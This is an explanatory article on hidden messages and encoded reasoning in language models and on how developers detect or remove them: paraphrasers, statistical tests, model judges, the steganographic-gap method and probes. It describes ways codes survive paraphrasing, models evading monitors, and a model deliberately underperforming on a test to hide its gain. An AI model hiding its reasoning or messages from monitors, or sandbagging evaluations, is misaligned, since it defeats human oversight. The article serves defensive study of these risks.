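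In 2025, Roger ran a larger test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He took 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led an early version of the model to correct answers in mathematics, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He fine-tuned one copy of the underlying base model on the paraphrases and another on the originals. Over 1,500 attempts at problems from a standard mathematics benchmark, the two copies were almost equally accurate. Copies that learned to answer without reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did far worse, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

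Roger thought the paraphraser must have broken at least a fifth of any code that existed, though not necessarily all of it. The code could then account for at most five times the gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, compared with a total benefit from reasoning of more than 50. By the same arithmetic, a gap of 5 points in some future model would mean a code could be worth up to 25 points, which would be much more worrying.

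Roger's method can fail because a paraphraser may change a pattern consistently without removing it. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, a model trained on the paraphrased text could learn the same code in its new form. Roger tried to prevent this by giving the paraphraser standard formatting rules and adding some randomness to its choices.

Paraphrasing the model's reasoning while it works, without retraining, would be more direct. But when Roger asked Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no rewording, its accuracy on the benchmark fell by 7%. A model can do worse after paraphrasing because the text looks unfamiliar, so a drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence that the reasoning contains a code than steady accuracy is that it doesn't. Both tests also used models far less capable than GPT-6 Astra.

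### Whether to paraphrase during training

If a paraphraser rewrites a model's reasoning during training, the model no longer benefits from private shorthand. For instance, if a paraphraser had changed o3's "watchers" to "observers", any special meaning the model had attached to the word would have been lost. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes such paraphrasing to stop the language of reasoning from drifting, since a model would do better by writing in a form the paraphraser can interpret.

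A model trained with a paraphraser may instead learn a code that survives paraphrasing. The roadmap therefore also suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If performance holds up, that is some evidence that the model isn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that a code adapted to the first would fail against the second.

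### What a faithful paraphrase leaves in place

A paraphraser has to preserve meaning, so it also preserves anything hidden in the choice of what to say. If a model illustrates a point with one of eight equally good examples, that choice can carry three bits, and rewording the example doesn't affect them. The order of ideas can carry more. Ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so the order of a list of ten tips could hold nearly 22 bits. A paraphraser could remove those bits by shuffling the tips, but it couldn't shuffle the steps of a recipe without changing the instructions.

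Roger and Greenblatt divide such failures into two kinds. Sometimes a weak paraphraser can interpret the text but can't write a good replacement. For example, it may flag a large prime number in cryptographic software as a possible hidden message but be unable to generate another suitable prime. In other cases, it can't interpret the text well enough to identify what it can change. Two instructions in a program may work in either order or in only one, and determining which can require thorough knowledge of the rest of the code.

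One remedy is to discourage text that is hard to paraphrase. Developers could penalise a model for using an unusual example when a standard one exists, or a prime number that doesn't come from a well-known library. They could also enforce coding style rules that leave fewer arbitrary choices. These measures would make text easier to paraphrase but would also remove some useful variety, and in research or creative work the unusual example may be the better one.

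The problem grows with the difference in ability between the two models. GPT-3.5 was one generation behind GPT-4. If developers trust only a model several generations behind, that model may be unable to reword advanced reasoning without introducing mistakes.

### Telling the paraphraser what to remove

Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that ordinary paraphrasing often failed to remove messages that depend more on how a model reasons than on its words. They tested four models with public weights on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. After paraphrasing, the receiver still recovered 30% to 86% of the messages in the mathematics reasoning and 89% to 99% of those in the science reasoning.

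More surprisingly, 76% to 90% of the messages that used particular phrases also survived on the science questions. This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, possibly because Zhou and May's paraphraser kept all the content of each step, while Roger and Greenblatt's most effective one kept only what the question required. When Zhou and May switched to a different paraphrasing model on the mathematics problems, the share of messages that got through rose by 29 percentage points for one sender and fell by 38 for another.

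Zhou and May propose a strategy-aware paraphraser as a defence. Developers tell it which feature of the reasoning may carry a message, and it removes or evens out that feature while keeping the rest of the meaning. They tested it with three of the models on the science questions.

| Model | Messages recovered, ordinary paraphrasing | Messages recovered, strategy-aware | Wrong bits, ordinary | Wrong bits, strategy-aware |
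|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% | 1.9% | 35% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% | 2.4% | 37% |

The messages averaged only four or five bits, so a receiver guessing at random would be right about one time in twenty. A 20% recovery rate is therefore closer to failure than it looks, though some information clearly still gets through.

This test gave the defender a large advantage, because the paraphraser was told exactly what to look for. A developer who doesn't know the code would have to guess, or list many features for the paraphraser to even out. Zhou and May tested the defence against one kind of code and on one set of questions, so it is unclear how well a longer list would work. A longer list could also make the reasoning less useful, since some habits of reasoning help a model reach the right answer.

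Ordinary paraphrasing reduced accuracy far less than removing written reasoning altogether. Models told to answer immediately scored 20 to 33 percentage points lower on the science questions and 28 to 43 points lower on mathematics. A model given the paraphrased reasoning without its final answer could work out the answer nearly as often as from the original, with a difference of about 1%.

### Traits passed on through training data

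Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. The same process could pass on broadly harmful behaviour. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, it is still unclear how this works, and the preferences tested were simple.

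In subliminal learning, training adjusts a student model's parameters to make the teacher's text more likely, and the same adjustments also move the student towards the teacher's preferences. The student doesn't decode anything, whereas a model that receives a hidden message reads it and can act on it at once, without any change to its parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a single direction in its internal activity that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's original instruction.

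Paraphrasing is a doubtful remedy because the paraphrasing model can pass its own traits to models trained on its output. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told copies of GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had them paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers trained new copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with copies trained on paraphrases from a neutral model.

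The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance. When the original sentences insulted dolphins or eagles, the preferences still rose by 18 and 13 points, respectively. Blank and colleagues found a similar effect with tigers in a Llama model.

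A paraphraser that developers use on training data must therefore be free of traits they don't want to pass on, even if it is too weak to read a hidden message. The strongest evidence for this comes from cases where the paraphraser and the student were copies of the same model, so a paraphraser from a different family than the student's is probably safer.

Limits on capacity don't offer much protection here either. Ten thousand paraphrases averaging 100 characters come to about a megabyte, so 3 bits per kilobyte would allow 3,000 bits, and choosing one of five animals takes fewer than 3. How strongly the trait passes on depends on the training method as well as the text. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose parameters could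 all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained by a common method that uses fewer resources and tightly restricts how the parameters can change did so 87% of the time.

Phantom Transfer is a related effect that also occurs between different families of models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that favoured a particular person, country or religion write short answers to ordinary instructions. They removed every answer in which a filter or an AI judge detected the preference, and trained student models on the rest. As one defence, they had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer before training. The table shows how often students then named the teacher's favourite as their own. Students trained on answers from a neutral teacher almost never named it.

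| Teacher's favourite | GPT-4.1, no paraphrasing | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, no paraphrasing | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Some of these reductions were larger than Draganov and colleagues suggest by calling them marginal. On average, the rate fell from 58% to 36%, and for Reagan on the smaller model it fell by more than two-thirds. Paraphrasing clearly didn't solve the problem, though. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so the rise for the United Kingdom could be chance.

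The likely reason is that part of the preference was in the meaning of the answers. The teacher that favoured the United Kingdom included "bin liners" in a list of things people forget to buy for a party. The AI judge caught this when the researchers told it exactly what to look for, and the paraphraser changed it to "trash bags". A less obvious slant, such as which items the teacher listed, would survive both. The effect was also stronger when the instructions were open-ended, which gave the teacher more freedom in what to say. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading the data.

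If so, Phantom Transfer is closer to a signal in the choice of examples than to a code in the wording, and paraphrasing fails against it for the same reason it fails against such a signal. Subliminal learning through faithful paraphrases is harder to explain this way, since Gisler and colleagues fixed the content in advance. They can't rule out slight differences in meaning, though.

Developers can check for an acquired trait by questioning the student after training, an option they don't have with a hidden message. When Draganov and colleagues asked students directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of the students that favoured Reagan, compared with 30% for a clean model. The method worked much less well on students that showed a preference only when a particular subject came up.

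## Detecting hidden content in text and reasoning

Developers also want to detect hidden messages, because paraphrasing leaves some codes intact and because a model that hides things needs investigating. They can look for hidden content in three main ways.

| Approach | What it needs | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the text statistically with normal text | Many examples of text with nothing hidden in it | Codes that leave the statistics unchanged | Harmless text of a kind missing from the examples |
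| Ask a model whether the text looks suspicious or illegible | A capable judge that knows roughly what to look for | Codes in text that reads naturally | Odd wording, foreign words, software glitches |
| Compare how much two readers gain from the text | One reader that may know the code, an equally able one that doesn't, and a task with known answers | Hidden content that doesn't help with the chosen task | A second reader that is simply less able |

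### Why garbled messages are easy to catch

The spelling in a garbled message is far from normal, so even a simple spelling checker will flag it, and a model judge will flag it as strange. A capable monitor can also repair the message about as well as the receiver can.

The monitor and the receiver fail to repair scrambled text in the same places, mainly on numbers and unfamiliar names. These failures matter more for the receiver because it needs the exact content. If it can't determine whether a room number is 258 or 285, it can't use the message, but the monitor can still detect that one agent is sending another a room number in scrambled letters.

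Small models are less reliable monitors, because frequent typing errors can lower their accuracy almost to chance. A developer who uses one to save money could miss a heavily garbled message, unless a spell checker sends such text to a larger model.

Repair doesn't help against a pattern code, because it discards the errors that carry the message. Counting those errors is a job for statistics.

### Comparing text with normal text

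Researchers have worked on statistical detection since long before chatbots existed. They usually train a program to tell ordinary text from encoded text by showing it examples of both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures of this general kind.

*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) points out that these detectors lose accuracy when new text or code differs from their training examples. It also warns against relying on tools that distinguish human from machine writing. The encoded and ordinary text may come from the same model, so these tools may be unable to tell them apart.

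There is a mathematical limit on how well any statistical test can do. In the standard definition, by the cryptographer Christian Cachin, the difference between encoded and ordinary text is

ε = average of ln [P₁(text) ÷ P₀(text)]

where P₁ is the probability of a text when the sender is hiding something, P₀ is its probability in ordinary writing, and the average is over encoded texts. If half the texts contain a hidden message, the best possible detector is right at most

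½ + ½ √(ε/2)

of the time. With ε at 0.02, this is 55%, barely better than guessing. But the differences add up over independent texts. A detector that examines 100 texts from the same sender faces a total ε of 2, and the formula then no longer rules out perfect detection. A sender who writes often therefore needs a much better code than one who writes once.

If ε is zero, no amount of text helps a detector. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) tested a scheme designed to reach that limit. Two trained detectors were right about 50% of the time, as they would be by guessing, and three human judges also struggled to pick out the encoded texts. Like Jiang's method, though, such schemes need a program that controls how the model picks its tokens. Codes that chatbots write unaided are cruder. Those in spelling and spacing are probably the easiest to find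 by counting errors, because chatbots normally make so few.

When hidden messages are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains a hidden message, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million texts, it catches 90 of the 100 hidden messages and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a paraphraser rewrites every flagged text, thousands of those rewrites are unnecessary. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless text in 11,000.

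Statistical comparison is hardest to apply to a model's reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Usman Anwar, Julianna Piskorz and colleagues, explains that the approach is circular because developers can't collect examples of normal reasoning without already knowing which reasoning contains nothing hidden. They also can't use examples from another model, since ordinary reasoning differs a great deal between models and training methods. For example, o3's odd wording would look abnormal compared with almost any other model's reasoning.

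### Asking a model to judge

A model judge needs no collection of normal text, because it has already learned how people write. In 2025, such judges could often detect hidden messages. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that models under ordinary conditions could not encode even short messages without a monitor detecting them. They succeeded when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on a scheme beforehand. Karpov's later monitor missed most of the codes in his counting task, where the models had also received a ready-made scheme.

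Judges do much better with a hint, as Claude did when Tailor and colleagues told it where in the text to look. A monitor in ordinary use gets no such hint, and giving it a long list of possible codes would probably lead it to find meaningless patterns.

Researchers also use judges to rate how readable a model's reasoning is, because illegible text might conceal something. Jose compared 14 models this way in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, but wrote their answers in coherent prose. The reasoning of Claude models was noticeably easier to read.

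At least some of the illegibility in R1's reasoning seems to have come from how the hosting provider ran the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of Jose's R1 experiment on difficult science questions, using the same code but a different provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Both providers apparently stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. If R1 had needed an illegible private language to reason, it should have used one with both providers.

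Different judges can also give the same text different scores, and a judge may rate Chinese words as illegible even when they make sense in their sentence. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* discusses the limits of such ratings and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. A high score is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of a code. A low score is no better as evidence that there is no code, since a well-designed one would be hidden in text that reads well.

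### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues propose detecting hidden messages by looking at what a text allows its readers to do. A hidden message is worth sending only if it helps whoever can read it, so its effects should appear in that reader's performance even if the text looks normal.

Their method has two readers. The receiver may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from the text minus the sentinel's gain:

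gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

Here R and S are the scores of the receiver and the sentinel, with the text (1) and without it (0). Suppose both score 40% without the text, but with it the receiver scores 80% and the sentinel 50%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three-quarters of the text's benefit to the receiver was unavailable to the sentinel.

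To test for encoded reasoning, developers have the suspect model and a second reader read the suspect model's text. Both must answer immediately, so that any improvement comes from the text and not from fresh thinking. Ideally, each score would be the best that reader could achieve under any instructions, but in practice researchers try a few prompts. If the text lowers a reader's score, they use its score without the text instead, so the gain is never negative.

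This method can reveal a code that no statistical test could find, but only if developers can intercept the text, show it to both readers, and safely test how they respond. The hidden message must also affect the task during the test, so the method would miss an instruction to act next month. Written reasoning usually meets these conditions, since developers can replay it in a closed test environment.

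### The Rot13 experiments

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the measure rises when text becomes harder for the sentinel to read. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reason about school mathematics, harder multiple-choice questions and series of coin flips. The same model served as both receiver and sentinel. It got its original reasoning as receiver and, as sentinel, a copy with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

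Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the researchers wrote out all the numbers and equations in words before applying it. The normalised gap then rose smoothly from 0, when none of the words were in cipher, to 1, when all of them were.

When the numbers stayed as digits, the gap on the mathematics and multiple-choice questions never exceeded 0.15, even with every word in cipher. The sentinel could apparently still pick out the answer from the numbers and equations, so text that a person would find unreadable did very little to hide the answer.

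The result was different when the task depended on the words. The researchers inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning and asked the readers which pieces contained one. The gap on this task grew sharply as more words were enciphered, while the gap on the mathematical answers stayed near zero. A developer who tested only whether a monitor could recover the answers would have concluded that it could read the text well enough, and would not have noticed that it failed to detect the remarks.

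These figures are weak evidence of how well a real monitor would handle Rot13. The sentinel had to answer within ten tokens, so it had no room to decode anything in writing. Any programmer could decode the whole text instantly. The receiver got the plain version, so it didn't use a cipher.

### Codes the models had learned

In a more realistic experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small Qwen model to follow a series of coin flips. The first wrote normally. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third wrote either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails.

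| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Writes normally | 0.92 |
| Two code words | Writes normally | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
| Writes normally | Writes normally | 0.01 |

In both middle rows, the sentinel lacked two of the receiver's code words, but the gaps were very different. A sentinel that has "Sun" and "Moon" can probably decode enough of the text to infer the rest. The number of missing words is therefore a poor measure of how much a code conceals.

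The gap also shrank when the researchers made the sentinel reason for longer about the two-word code before answering, and the sentinel more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads. They then used the gap to train a paraphraser, rewarding it for making the text useful to the sentinel without changing the receiver's answers. This paraphraser nearly closed the gap on the four-word code by making the reasoning readable, whereas an ordinary paraphraser might have closed it by destroying the information.

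In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaced pairs of letters. The model had to write a program with a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the readers had to find that input from the model's reasoning. As the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000, the fine-tuned model's advantage over every sentinel grew. Surprisingly, the gap was larger for sentinels based on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4.1. Perhaps GPT-4.1 shares tendencies with its fine-tuned copy that help it read the cipher, or perhaps GPT-5's safety training made it less likely to attempt the task.

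### Finding a fair sentinel

The sentinel is the weakest point of the method. It should match the receiver in every ability except knowledge of the code, but there may be no such sentinel for a new leading model. An older or smaller model might do worse because it can't follow difficult but honest reasoning. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message, where a noisy clue lets a capable reader answer correctly 69% of the time while a reader too weak to use it stays at 50%. The method would report a 19-point gap.

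A weak sentinel can also cause the test to miss a real code. Suppose the sentinel in the worked example had scored 10% without the text and 50% with it. It would have gained 40 points, the same as the receiver, so the gap would be zero even though the sentinel still got half the answers wrong. Something similar happened in the Rot13 test, where a 3-billion-parameter sentinel produced negative gaps at low levels of encoding because the text could improve its score more than the larger model's.

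A copy of the receiver has the right abilities but may be able to read the code, as Gemini could with its own word-length codes. A model from another company might differ in too many other ways. A version saved before reinforcement learning is probably the best choice for finding a code that arose during that training, but it may lack skills unrelated to the code that the training added. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels. If the gap persists even with very capable sentinels, a hidden code becomes a better explanation than a difference in ability.

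Their largest test shows how misleading one sentinel can be. It used fictional loan applications in which the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always determined the correct decision, while the financial facts alone indicated it only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained models to write and read summaries that conveyed nationality through one of six codes. The sentinel learned the same task from 1,500 ordinary summaries and scored 68.2% on other ordinary summaries, while the trained receivers scored 100% with every code.

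| What conveyed nationality | Sentinel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | 48% |
| Numbered lists or dashes | 66% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% |
| A neutral report, or doubts about information nobody had asked for | 52% |
| A favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 72% |

The method found a gap for all six codes, including two carried by the meaning of the text, which paraphrasing barely affected. With a fair sentinel, the gap should have been about 30 points, the difference between a reader given the nationality and one given only the facts, but for the headings it was 52. Those summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the sentinel had learned from, and the sentinel tended to approve every loan. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose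 to 65.2%. About a third of the original gap had therefore come from unfamiliar style rather than the code.

The same rewriting didn't help with the invented doubts. The researchers think this larger gap was real, because the summary also contained misleading statements that only the receiver knew to ignore.

### Codes that everyone can read

In a separate experiment on loans, Anwar and colleagues let a model find its own way to convey nationality. They rewarded a Qwen model for correct decisions based on its own summaries and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to write negatively about English applicants, for whom the correct decision was always rejection, and positively about Welsh ones.

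An untrained copy of the model could use this slant just as well. Both readers predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time, and the normalised gap was −1 because the untrained copy started from a lower score and gained twice as much. Under this definition, the summaries contained no steganography. That makes sense if the question is whether a monitor *could* extract the information. But a gap of zero doesn't mean that the text is harmless, because an ordinary monitor might still miss the bias, which a bank would certainly want to know about.

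The model might have found a private code with more training. According to Anwar and colleagues, this experiment was inspired by an earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model also began with tone. After much more reinforcement learning, that model moved to a code that an untrained model could no longer read. This is one of the few reported cases in which a model developed such a code during training without being given one, though the code had to convey only one fact about each applicant.

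### What the gap can miss

The result depends on the task the developer chooses. A hidden serial number identifying which company's model wrote a text would produce no gap on a mathematics problem, because the number doesn't help anyone solve the problem. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage, since developers care most about hidden information that has consequences. But developers also have to guess those consequences in advance and know the right answers to the test.

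Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone could construct a hidden message that produces no gap on any listed task but does on another. Adding tasks never reduces coverage and may rule out more messages.

A hidden message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no, and the text secretly encodes only whether that answer matches a coin flip the receiver will see later. During a test without the coin, even the receiver learns nothing about the answer from the hidden bit, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver sees the coin, it can work out the answer. For a real model, the missing information might be a web page that the testers didn't reproduce, or the knowledge that the test is over.

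A model that recognises the test could also answer badly on purpose to reduce its apparent gain. But ignoring its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious, and to close the gap exactly it would need to know how well the sentinel reads. Developers can make this harder to learn by keeping the sentinel secret or using several.

### Looking inside the model

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can look for hidden content there. Brauer and colleagues, for example, recovered intermediate results from activity at filler dots. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside a model as it processes text.

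*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) applies probes to models fine-tuned to leak a secret through their choice of words. The secret has 32 bits, each carried by one output token. A defender who knows the coding scheme can use a separate probe to predict each bit. A defender who doesn't know it can use a probe that tries to reconstruct the secret from the activity at all 32 tokens together. In later layers, probes found the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models than in the original ones, even though the researchers had designed the codes to be hard to recover from the text. The bit-by-bit probes generally did worse when fine-tuning had changed all of a model's parameters.

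The comparison with the original model is essential because a model's internal activity contains much that it never writes down, so finding the secret there doesn't by itself show that the text carries it. The method therefore needs the original model, as well as access to the suspect model's internal activity and training examples whose secrets the defender already knows. A company that suspects tampering with an open model could have all of these, but they would be much harder to get for a model that had developed its own code for unknown content.

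Models may also have some control over their internal activity. *Neural Chameleons*, a 2025 study cited in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), reports that language models can learn to hide their thoughts from activation monitors they haven't encountered before.

### Testing for the ability instead of the message

Developers might not need to catch a hidden message if they could show that a model cannot use one to reason. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (4 December 2026), Shiromani and colleagues proposed testing for this ability through transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another.

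With a reliable test of this kind, developers wouldn't have to guess which outputs contain a code, as they do when examining individual texts, and false alarms on odd but harmless wording would matter less. But a positive result would only justify closer monitoring. It wouldn't show that the model had hidden anything, because a model that has the ability may never use it. A negative result would apply only to the version tested, so developers would have to repeat the test after further training.
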